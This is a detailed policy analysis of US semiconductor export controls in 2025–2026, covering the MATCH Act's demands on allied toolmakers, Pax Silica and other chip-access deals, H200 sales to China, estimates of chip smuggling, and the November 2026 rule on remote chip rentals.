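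Both texts also count Chinese toolmakers' facilities as listed plants, so these companies would lose the ordinary parts they can still buy today, to the extent that US law applies. Existing factories in China are exempt from the countrywide ban as long as they remain foreign-owned. The exemption protects Samsung in Xi'an, SK Hynix in Wuxi and TSMC in Nanjing, which removes a strong reason for South Korea and Taiwan to oppose the bill.

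American diplomats would start asking allies for equivalent controls on the day the bill became law. The two texts differ on what follows.

| | Senate text | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of machines and plants due | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Finding that leads to US controls | The ally has not matched them, diplomacy has failed, and further delay would materially undermine US security | The ally has not matched them |
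| Allied servicing of listed Chinese plants | Needs a US licence, with a policy of refusal | Needs a US licence |
| Expiry | None | Five years |

The Senate process could therefore last 240 days and the House process 300. The required finding may matter more than the deadlines. Under the House text, officials only have to compare an ally's rules with American rules. Under the Senate text, an administration that wanted to keep negotiating could argue that diplomacy had not yet failed, although the text gives it no third option after the deadline.

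If an ally has not complied, the Commerce Department must impose controls on its companies' machines. It can claim jurisdiction over a finished machine or restrict the American parts that go into it. The second method would be hard for ASML to escape because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for its deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines in San Diego. Washington could make their export conditional on the finished machine not going to China. The House text names DUV light sources as a component officials must assess. It would also have BIS write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties. ChinaTalk lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology among the possible consequences.

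An ally could still end the US controls later by adopting equivalent ones. If it then weakened its own controls, the Commerce Department would have 60 days to restore the US ones.

### The softened rule on servicing

Servicing is the largest remaining difference between American and allied controls. Both texts define it broadly to include repairs, software updates, calibration, training and remote advice. The original Senate bill would have made allied companies apply for a US licence to do any of this at a listed Chinese plant, and told officials to refuse. Eastland reports that the version cleared for the defence bill keeps the licence requirement but no longer bans the work outright, which is close to the House committee's wording. The effect now depends heavily on how BIS treats the applications. It could refuse all of them, or it could approve routine maintenance, which would change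 little for the Chinese factories.

Estimates of a real ban's effects vary. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, says yields at Chinese factories would suffer within 12 to 18 months. It also reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take longer to hurt them. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines would stop working within a year, but doubts this. If ASML and Tokyo Electron left, the Chinese engineers they employ at these sites would still be available for hire. Spare parts such as lasers would probably be harder to replace than people.

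ASML faces a further risk. According to the Hindustan Times, a pseudonymous lithography specialist expects that the abandoned machines would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to build its own machines. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 36 votes to 8 in April. The sponsors then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. The full House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). House and Senate negotiators still had to agree on a common text.

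Eastland reported on 4 December that the negotiators had agreed to include the MATCH Act with minimal changes and expected to release the common text within days. At that point neither chamber had voted on the text and President Trump had not signed it. The final deadline for allies was not public. The Hindustan Times gives it as eight months, which fits both the House's 240 days and the Senate's 150 days plus the full extension.

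### The sponsors' case

According to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*, the bill's stated aim is to protect the American lead in AI by denying Chinese companies chipmaking equipment they cannot build themselves. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, says in its endorsement, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), that the bill would close the "allied gap" in the present controls. In its view, the three governments agreed long ago that China should not make advanced AI chips, but two of them still let their companies help it do so.

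ChinaTalk also argues that allies should apply the same controls out of fairness. American toolmakers gave up servicing work that can bring in up to a quarter of a firm's income, assuming that companies in allied countries would soon do the same.

The sponsors also want to bind American presidents. BIS wrote the existing controls and could repeal them, and the administration's reversals on the H20 and H200 suggest it might trade them away. If Congress put the equipment controls into law, a president could no longer offer to lift them in a deal with China. Under the House text, that protection would last five years.

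### The European objections and the replies to them

The Dutch government mainly objects to Washington deciding its export controls. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* reports that he said the Netherlands wants to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands but must do so voluntarily. By November he was telling the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its laws, according to ANP's *Kabinet over Match Act*. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

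France has backed the Dutch. Its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that all EU instruments remained available but that France would not react impulsively, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. Chinese state media have an interest in a quarrel among allies, but the article takes its quotations from Reuters and Bloomberg.

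The sponsors can reply that the bill puts agreement first. The Senate text calls a negotiated settlement, with positive incentives, "the best and most sustainable path". An ally that adopts equivalent controls would also keep issuing its own licences, as the Dutch have done for the 1970i and 1980i since 2024. This answers only part of the objection, because Congress would already have decided what the Dutch licensing office must refuse, and the House text forbids officials to use the extension to accept anything weaker.

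Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls already work and that "there is no leakage". European companies may well obey European rules, but the sponsors object to servicing and sales that those rules allow.

Cost is the other European concern. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimates that a complete ban on servicing would cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%, IO+ reports. The bill's supporters answer that American firms have had the same kind of loss since 2022. Replacing the ban with a licence requirement should reduce the damage, though by how much depends on BIS.

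Dassen also argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. In principle the bill accounts for this, since it targets equipment that China cannot yet make well in volume. But ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level advanced chips require, so cutting off foreign tools could give Chinese toolmakers a market they are almost ready to serve. The argument is much weaker for lithography, where Tom's Hardware finds no Chinese equivalent in volume production.

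IO+ reports that some Europeans also accuse Washington of inconsistency, because it has let Nvidia sell AI chips to China while trying to stop ASML from selling machines there. IO+ names two members of the European Parliament among the bill's critics, Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands and Bernd Lange of Germany. They warn that selective enforcement could erode European trust in American leadership on technology. German industry also has a direct stake, because both texts cover components and ASML's machines use German optics.

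Part of the answer is that the bill's supporters also oppose the chip sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, backs both the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. ChinaTalk also argues that a law on equipment would keep the tools for making advanced chips restricted, whatever a president decides about the chips themselves. The charge still has some force, because the AI Overwatch Act would leave H200 sales to the administration's discretion and guarantee its ban for only 18 months, while Europe would face equipment controls for at least five years.

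American opponents of the bill also worry that a fixed test could prevent a better deal. Amuse on X imagines the Dutch offering to immediately stop servicing the most capable machines at several advanced Chinese plants in exchange for continued case-by-case licensing for some older factories. A president might reasonably prefer that to a broader restriction that takes effect much later, but the bill would let him accept it only if it had the same practical effect as the American controls. Supporters reply that a deadline strengthens his bargaining position because the Dutch would know that he has to act.

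That reply assumes the Dutch would expect him to enforce the law. Sjoerdsma has said that if the bill passes, his government will ask the administration not to enforce it. ChinaTalk expects officials to do little more than the minimum. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

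## Access to chips as a reward for partners

The United States also offers its partners access to advanced chips in return for protecting technology. A government that wants large AI data centres on its territory needs American-designed processors, and the US government can influence how many it gets and on what terms. Since January 2025, US administrations have tried a worldwide ranking of countries, deals with individual governments, a programme to sell complete AI systems, and Pax Silica, a partnership that also gives members a say.

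Access to chips is a useful reward only for countries that cannot already buy them freely. Dutch and Japanese companies can generally import chips without a US licence, so the offer means little to the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries whose chipmaking machines matter most to the controls. Access is far more valuable to the Gulf states, which have money and energy but need licences.

### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

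The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but eased the requirement according to the country's tier. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, could have imported almost freely. China and other embargoed countries would have remained shut out. The more than 100 countries in between would have faced a cap, which the Biden White House described as about 50,000 advanced processors per country, or 100,000 if the country's government agreed to align its export controls and technology security with America's.

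Approved data-centre operators could exceed the ceiling under two kinds of authorisation, which had their own security conditions, according to Mondaq. Companies from top-tier countries could build in most of the world, but could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could have put up to 70,000 in India. A company from a middle-tier country could apply to build capacity equivalent to up to about 320,000 processors in a single country over two years.

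The doubled ceiling was the clearest exchange of chips for protection that Washington has proposed, because a government could see in advance what it had to do and what it would get. But the ranking caused resentment. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, and a European Commission spokesman complained of "second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Nvidia and AMD argued that countries facing limits might turn to Chinese suppliers. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) recounts that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) objected to the idea of staying at least a generation behind the frontier.

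BIS gave the diplomatic damage as one reason for abandoning the rule in May 2025, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also removed the special authorisation for data centres and the control on exporting model weights, the parameters needed to run a copy of a model. Because BIS never enforced the ceilings, nobody knows whether governments would have tightened their own controls to get higher ones.

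### Deals with single governments

The Trump administration preferred to bargain country by country. In May 2025, during the president's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE agreed to bring its security rules closer to America's, prevent the diversion of chips, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

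The chips came later and in smaller numbers than the announcement suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the same number to Humain of Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. If a GB300 is at least as powerful as a B200, G42's approval covers at least about 80,000 H100 equivalents, well above the Diffusion Rule's ordinary ceiling for the whole UAE. G42 could have applied to exceed that ceiling as an approved operator, but it would have had to meet published conditions.

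A deal with a single country can reflect what that country has to offer, such as capital or electricity, and lets Washington withhold licences until the partner has done its part. But other governments cannot easily tell what they would have to do to get the same treatment. The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes between allies, which help build the technology, and clients, which buy it on terms that Washington sets and can change.

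The UAE has since obtained a more durable concession. Holland & Knight reports that, under the November 2026 rule, shipments to the country need a licence unless the transaction involves only pre-approved entities. The exception benefits named companies rather than the whole country.

### Selling complete AI systems

The American AI Exports Program began with an executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of processors, networks, AI models, security measures and applications. The Commerce Department then chooses which packages get diplomatic help and federal financing. A partner gets help buying American technology, including financing it might not find elsewhere, but no guaranteed number of chips.

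Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, described the commercial aim in a speech published by the Hudson Institute, saying the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". A foreign customer that builds its services on American chips and models is less likely to switch to Huawei.

The programme offers less to countries that have technology of their own to sell. The Atlantic Council finds that foreign companies appear ineligible to take part in the groups. In February 2026 a White House official announced a separate initiative to include partner countries' companies, but the Commerce Department's guidance a month later did not mention it. Members of Pax Silica do get a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products.

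### What the members of Pax Silica signed

The *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025 covers most of what an AI industry needs, from minerals and energy to chips, networks and frontier models. Its signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The text sets no quantities, deadlines or penalties and does not define a trusted partner.

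Seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026). The later names below come from MeriTalk, dpa-AFX's *Norway Joins US-led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) and Global Times' *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*.

| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
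| January 2026 | Qatar |
| By May 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

Kertai counted 25 signatories by August, two more than the table names. Taiwan takes part but has not signed.

The Netherlands attended the launch of Pax Silica but resisted American requests to sign for half a year. It signed on 23 June 2026, the same day as Germany, Greece and the EU, for which the senior Commission official Roberto Viola signed, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. That month the Dutch trade minister was in Washington lobbying against the MATCH Act. Membership has not exempted the Netherlands from the bill.

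The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the signing as an opportunity for European business and a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". Global Times, citing Euronews, reports that France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", while the Commission said the declaration was not legally binding and would not affect the EU's own decisions. If the Commission is right, the declaration takes little independence from Europe, but it also gives European buyers no enforceable right to chips.

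At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which makes the partnership look larger than it is. Lithuania, for example, signed it, but its foreign minister was still only planning to join the main declaration in September, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed a further declaration about what they should protect. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The declaration, which Tulsa Today reproduces in full, names two broad categories instead of listing individual products.

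"Sensitive technologies" include the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, along with the means of producing them. They qualify if their theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if their unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant security risks. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, transport, communications, energy and the digital systems that manage them, where disruption or a data leak would cause significant harm.

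An EUV machine would clearly qualify as a sensitive technology, but a replacement part for an older DUV machine might not, and allies already disagree about such cases. An agreed definition could make later negotiations easier, but each signatory still applies it under its own laws.

The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed subjects are:

- policies that favour innovation
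- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

Three days after the signing, WAM, the UAE's state news agency, still called the groups "proposed" in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Delegates had discussed what they might deliver over the next six months.

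The United Kingdom appears to be the only European government to have signed by early December. The absence of the Netherlands and Germany matters because the definition covers chipmaking machines and their components. Taiwan has not signed either, which leaves Japan and South Korea as the only major foreign suppliers on the list.

### Membership and permission to buy

A country's access to chips depends little on whether it belongs to Pax Silica. Companies in France and Canada, which have not signed, can generally import AI processors without a US licence, while those in Kazakhstan, which has signed, still need one because BIS bases its licence requirements on its own country groups. The partnership's promises do not oblige BIS to approve an application, and the Elcano Royal Institute points out that the declaration neither creates nor removes any legal instrument.

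A buyer's binding obligations are in its licence conditions. If G42 broke the conditions of its approval, the Commerce Department could stop further shipments and impose penalties. If a government ignored the San Francisco Declaration, the others could complain or leave it out of future projects, but they have no agreed procedure for punishing it.

### Protecting technology or developing it safely

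These arrangements mainly govern who can obtain the technology. None of them makes a country's access to chips depend on how safely its companies develop AI. The Diffusion Rule would have required approved operators to secure their data centres, but not to test a model for dangerous abilities before training a larger one. The UAE's commitments also centre on security and preventing the diversion of chips.

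Data-centre security makes some AI accidents and crimes less likely, because a thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards. But it doesn't stop a company from developing a dangerous model itself and releasing it without adequate tests.

A private agreement came somewhat closer to setting a safety condition. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the companies gave the US and Emirati governments assurances about responsible AI development and security. But Microsoft's public description of the agreement included no tests that G42's models had to pass for the company to receive more chips.

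The Pax Silica Declaration calls trustworthy AI systems essential to the members' security and prosperity, but imposes no related duty on them. By contrast, the statement on AI opportunity commits its signatories to policies that favor growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

The working group on security and resilience could eventually write common safety standards. So far it seems to focus more on cybersecurity, since the UAE's delegate discussed protecting AI models with the president of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. The Atlantic Council wants Pax Silica to develop common standards, mainly so that American products can enter partners' markets more easily. Making access to chips conditional on safe development is still only an idea, and it is meant for a different kind of coalition.

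### What Pax Silica has produced

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in its membership. He still thinks it is the best available group for the purpose, partly because the United States can negotiate separate agreements that suit each partner. That is a fair defence of a loose declaration, provided the separate agreements follow.

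None of the projects Bean lists has yet given a partner more chips. They are a training initiative with Stanford University, a pilot project to modernise ports and customs in Panama, and a proposed fund with investors from Japan, Singapore and the UAE. The Panama project could help officials track chip shipments.

The most ambitious project is an industrial hub of about 4,000 acres in the Philippines, which would be the first site developed under Pax Silica. The Philippines has signed the general declaration, but in November it had not yet signed the framework agreement for the hub. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports that the country's Board of Investments expected a signature by the end of the year, and that opponents fear the hub will damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities.

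New members have also changed the partnership's purpose. Early on, the Elcano Royal Institute attributed India's exclusion to its lack of frontier capabilities. India joined within months, and countries with much smaller chip industries had joined by June. A wide membership helps with minerals and ports but makes it harder to agree on strict controls. The ten signatories in San Francisco may become a smaller working core, although without the Dutch they would lack ASML.

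Singapore is the clearest example of how little protection membership gives. It was a founding signatory and also signed in San Francisco on 15 November. BIS issued its new rule the same day, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), though most accounts date it to the next day. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore because of what BIS calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

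Washington had grounds for concern. Nvidia recorded 22% of its global chip revenue in Singapore, but companies there used only about 1% of the chips, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most of the rest went straight to other countries. Such sales can be ordinary trade, but they make the chips harder to trace.

The new requirement also affects companies that use their chips locally. Singtel, a Singaporean telecoms company, says its AI platform serves only users in Singapore, mostly public bodies and researchers, yet the company now needs licences. An American company in the same building can avoid the requirement if it meets reporting conditions, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* explains.

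Rewarding partners when they protect technology and restricting them when they don't would be consistent, but the sequence also suggests that US departments were not working together. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, while the State Department runs Pax Silica. WilmerHale takes the announcement's wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Kevin Chen reports in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Helberg has since said he wants Singapore to help set the standard for trusted AI data centres.

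Singapore is now negotiating its own terms, much as the Gulf states did. Wong has offered to help American officials check how companies use chips in the country, and his government is seeking "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, published in The Business Times on 4 December, reported that shipments were stalling while companies and their suppliers worked out what the rule required.

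## Licensed sales, diverted chips and rented computing power

Chinese companies have three ways to obtain foreign-made computing power. They can buy the chips that Washington allows, buy restricted chips diverted from another country, or rent chips in a data centre abroad. Sellers report legal sales, but only in broad terms. Nobody publishes totals for smuggled or rented chips, so estimates of those vary by a factor of five or more.

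### Legal sales of the H20 and H200

Until April 2025 Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts these sales at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). An H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, so Nvidia sold roughly 1.5 million chips. BIS then required a licence, which blocked sales for about three months. Washington allowed sales again in July, but Beijing restricted imports and sales did not resume.

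In December 2025, after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, while The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* says it is about twice as powerful. The right figure depends on the task. The H200 processes data nearly seven times as fast as the H20, which matters most in training, but it reads its memory only about 20% faster.

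Under the January 2026 rule on these sales, shipments to China could not exceed 50% of the quantity sold to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and Nvidia had to pay a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, calculated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips.

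*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved sales of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, based on licensing records released by a House committee chairman. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. By May, Nvidia and AMD had not shipped any of the chips.

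Some shipped later, but in practice Beijing limited H200 sales in 2026 more than Washington did. It let few of the chips in because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

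On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive five days earlier, amid reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips. US officials suspected the former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

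Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Some outlets reported this as H200 revenue, but Nvidia did not say how much came from each chip. The figure also seems too low given the reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At a hypothetical $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 H200s. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the 600,000 as sales, or one of the reports is wrong.

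Confirmed H200 deliveries are probably in the tens of thousands. If Beijing released the whole stock, China would gain computing power equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, nearly three times what it got from all the H20s sold before April 2025.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for BIS, defended the licensed sales as a way to strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Huang argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Beijing's refusal weakens both arguments, since a sale cannot keep Chinese companies on American technology if their government blocks delivery. IAPS opposed the sales, arguing that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips in China, so the military would benefit too. There is some evidence for this concern. In October a US-blacklisted university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s,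 according to procurement records cited in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

Chinese companies also buy weaker products that need no licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing the Financial Times, says they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026. They also reportedly ordered over 6 million of a newer model, at least twice what Nvidia could make in 2027. These cards mostly suit simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before a model starts to answer.

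### How many restricted chips smugglers have moved

In a typical diversion case, a company outside China buys servers in its own name, and brokers then move them to China. Because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then be sold in China, Epoch AI estimates the total number of smuggled chips using evidence of both diversion and sales.

At the supply end, it lists the cases that prosecutors and journalists have described, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. The other involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, though Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's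 sites. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China.

Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The second adjustment has a much larger effect. If 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips really reached China and investigators had found 80% of all smuggling, the true total would be about 160,000. It would be 520,000 if they had found 25%, and 1.3 million if they had found only 10%. Epoch AI considers this range of detection rates plausible and takes 25% as its middle value, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because none exist for chip smuggling. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

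For its estimate based on resales, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists' accounts suggest there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, and each could have sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a middleman, which gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100 equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

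Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on the supply-side estimate. This gives a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million through the end of 2025. Averaging narrows the range because an extreme result from one estimate is usually paired with an ordinary one from the other. That is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but both use some of the same cases, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

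Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) earlier estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results in H100e as follows, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | uses the CNAS figure | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
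| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates differ more in the types of chips they assume than in the number. For 2024, CNAS estimates about 136,000 chips and Epoch AI 169,000, but Epoch AI assumes a larger share of H100s and H200s and fewer of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were from the newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200. The similar totals support each other less than they appear to, because Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS.

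Epoch AI found in September 2026 that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because exporters in Malaysia have reason to hide restricted chips, while importers in China have little, since selling the chips is legal there. If the missing $3.2 billion bought as much computing power per dollar as the servers in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. But customs agencies often disagree about the value and origin of ordinary goods, and some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips.

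C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, also found diverted chips in trade data and Chinese government records. It says its totals are almost certainly too low because it used only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

Despite smuggling, advanced chips cost far more in China than elsewhere. A rack of Nvidia's B300 processors that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly cost $2.8 million in China in the autumn of 2026. The difference suggests that smugglers cannot meet demand, and it gives them a strong incentive to continue.

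### Why estimates of rented computing power differ so much

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent one in Malaysia or Japan. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. Chinese companies did not need to hide these arrangements. Tencent, for example, agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Those chips provide about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s.

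The practice grew after Washington restricted the H20. Alibaba and ByteDance moved some training of their newest models to Southeast Asia, Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. DeepSeek was an exception because it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans.

The published estimates of this trade run from 670,000 to 9 million H100e, both from King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. For the higher figure, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had supplied by the end of 2025. Excluding chips that went to China or to companies that do not rent them out leaves about 16 million, of which American AI laboratories use about 5 million. After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, King is left with about 9 million that anyone could rent.

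That is a ceiling, since Chinese companies would have to rent every available chip to reach it. The figure of 670,000 is the total of the rentals journalists have reported, so it leaves out any they missed. King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000. Even that amount would increase China's access to advanced computing power by about 60%, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

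Later estimates are somewhat higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates about 1.2 million in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models.

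Construction in Southeast Asia makes a figure of around a million plausible. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100e added between January and October 2026 at sites whose tenants are probably Chinese, nearly all in the Malaysian state of Johor. The tenants are uncertain because it is easier to see a data centre being built than to find out who rents it. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* named rentals and smuggling as the main reasons that nobody could estimate China's computing power precisely. It called for a requirement that cloud providers identify their customers.

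### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS's rule of 19 November adopts that idea and adds a limit. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. That is about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 of the newer B200s, at 36,000 each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the rounder figure of 750 H100s.

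This is very little for training a frontier model. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. But a cluster of that size can serve a model to a fair number of users, so the limit also affects companies that only want to run models they have already trained.

Linked data centres count together if they share resources or divide work. Ten connected sites that each rented 400 H100s to the same Chinese company would count as one cluster of 4,000. Small rentals from unconnected providers would each stay under the limit but would be of little use for a large training run, which needs fast connections between chips.

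BIS expects suppliers to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if an operator will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The limit applies to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and to customers from other countries if they train or supply models for Chinese companies.

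The rule also covers chips that are already installed. An operator that starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company needs a licence, even if it bought the chips for someone else. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS also interprets its older rule as covering data centres where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the capacity.

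The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is mainly meant to prevent diversion. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become top-ten importers of AI chips as direct exports to China became harder. BIS will consider how well each government controls its own exports and cooperates with American investigators. Even under their exemption, American companies need permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

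### What the rule leaves open

ChinaTalk points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Johor could, for now, rent one in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to correct this.

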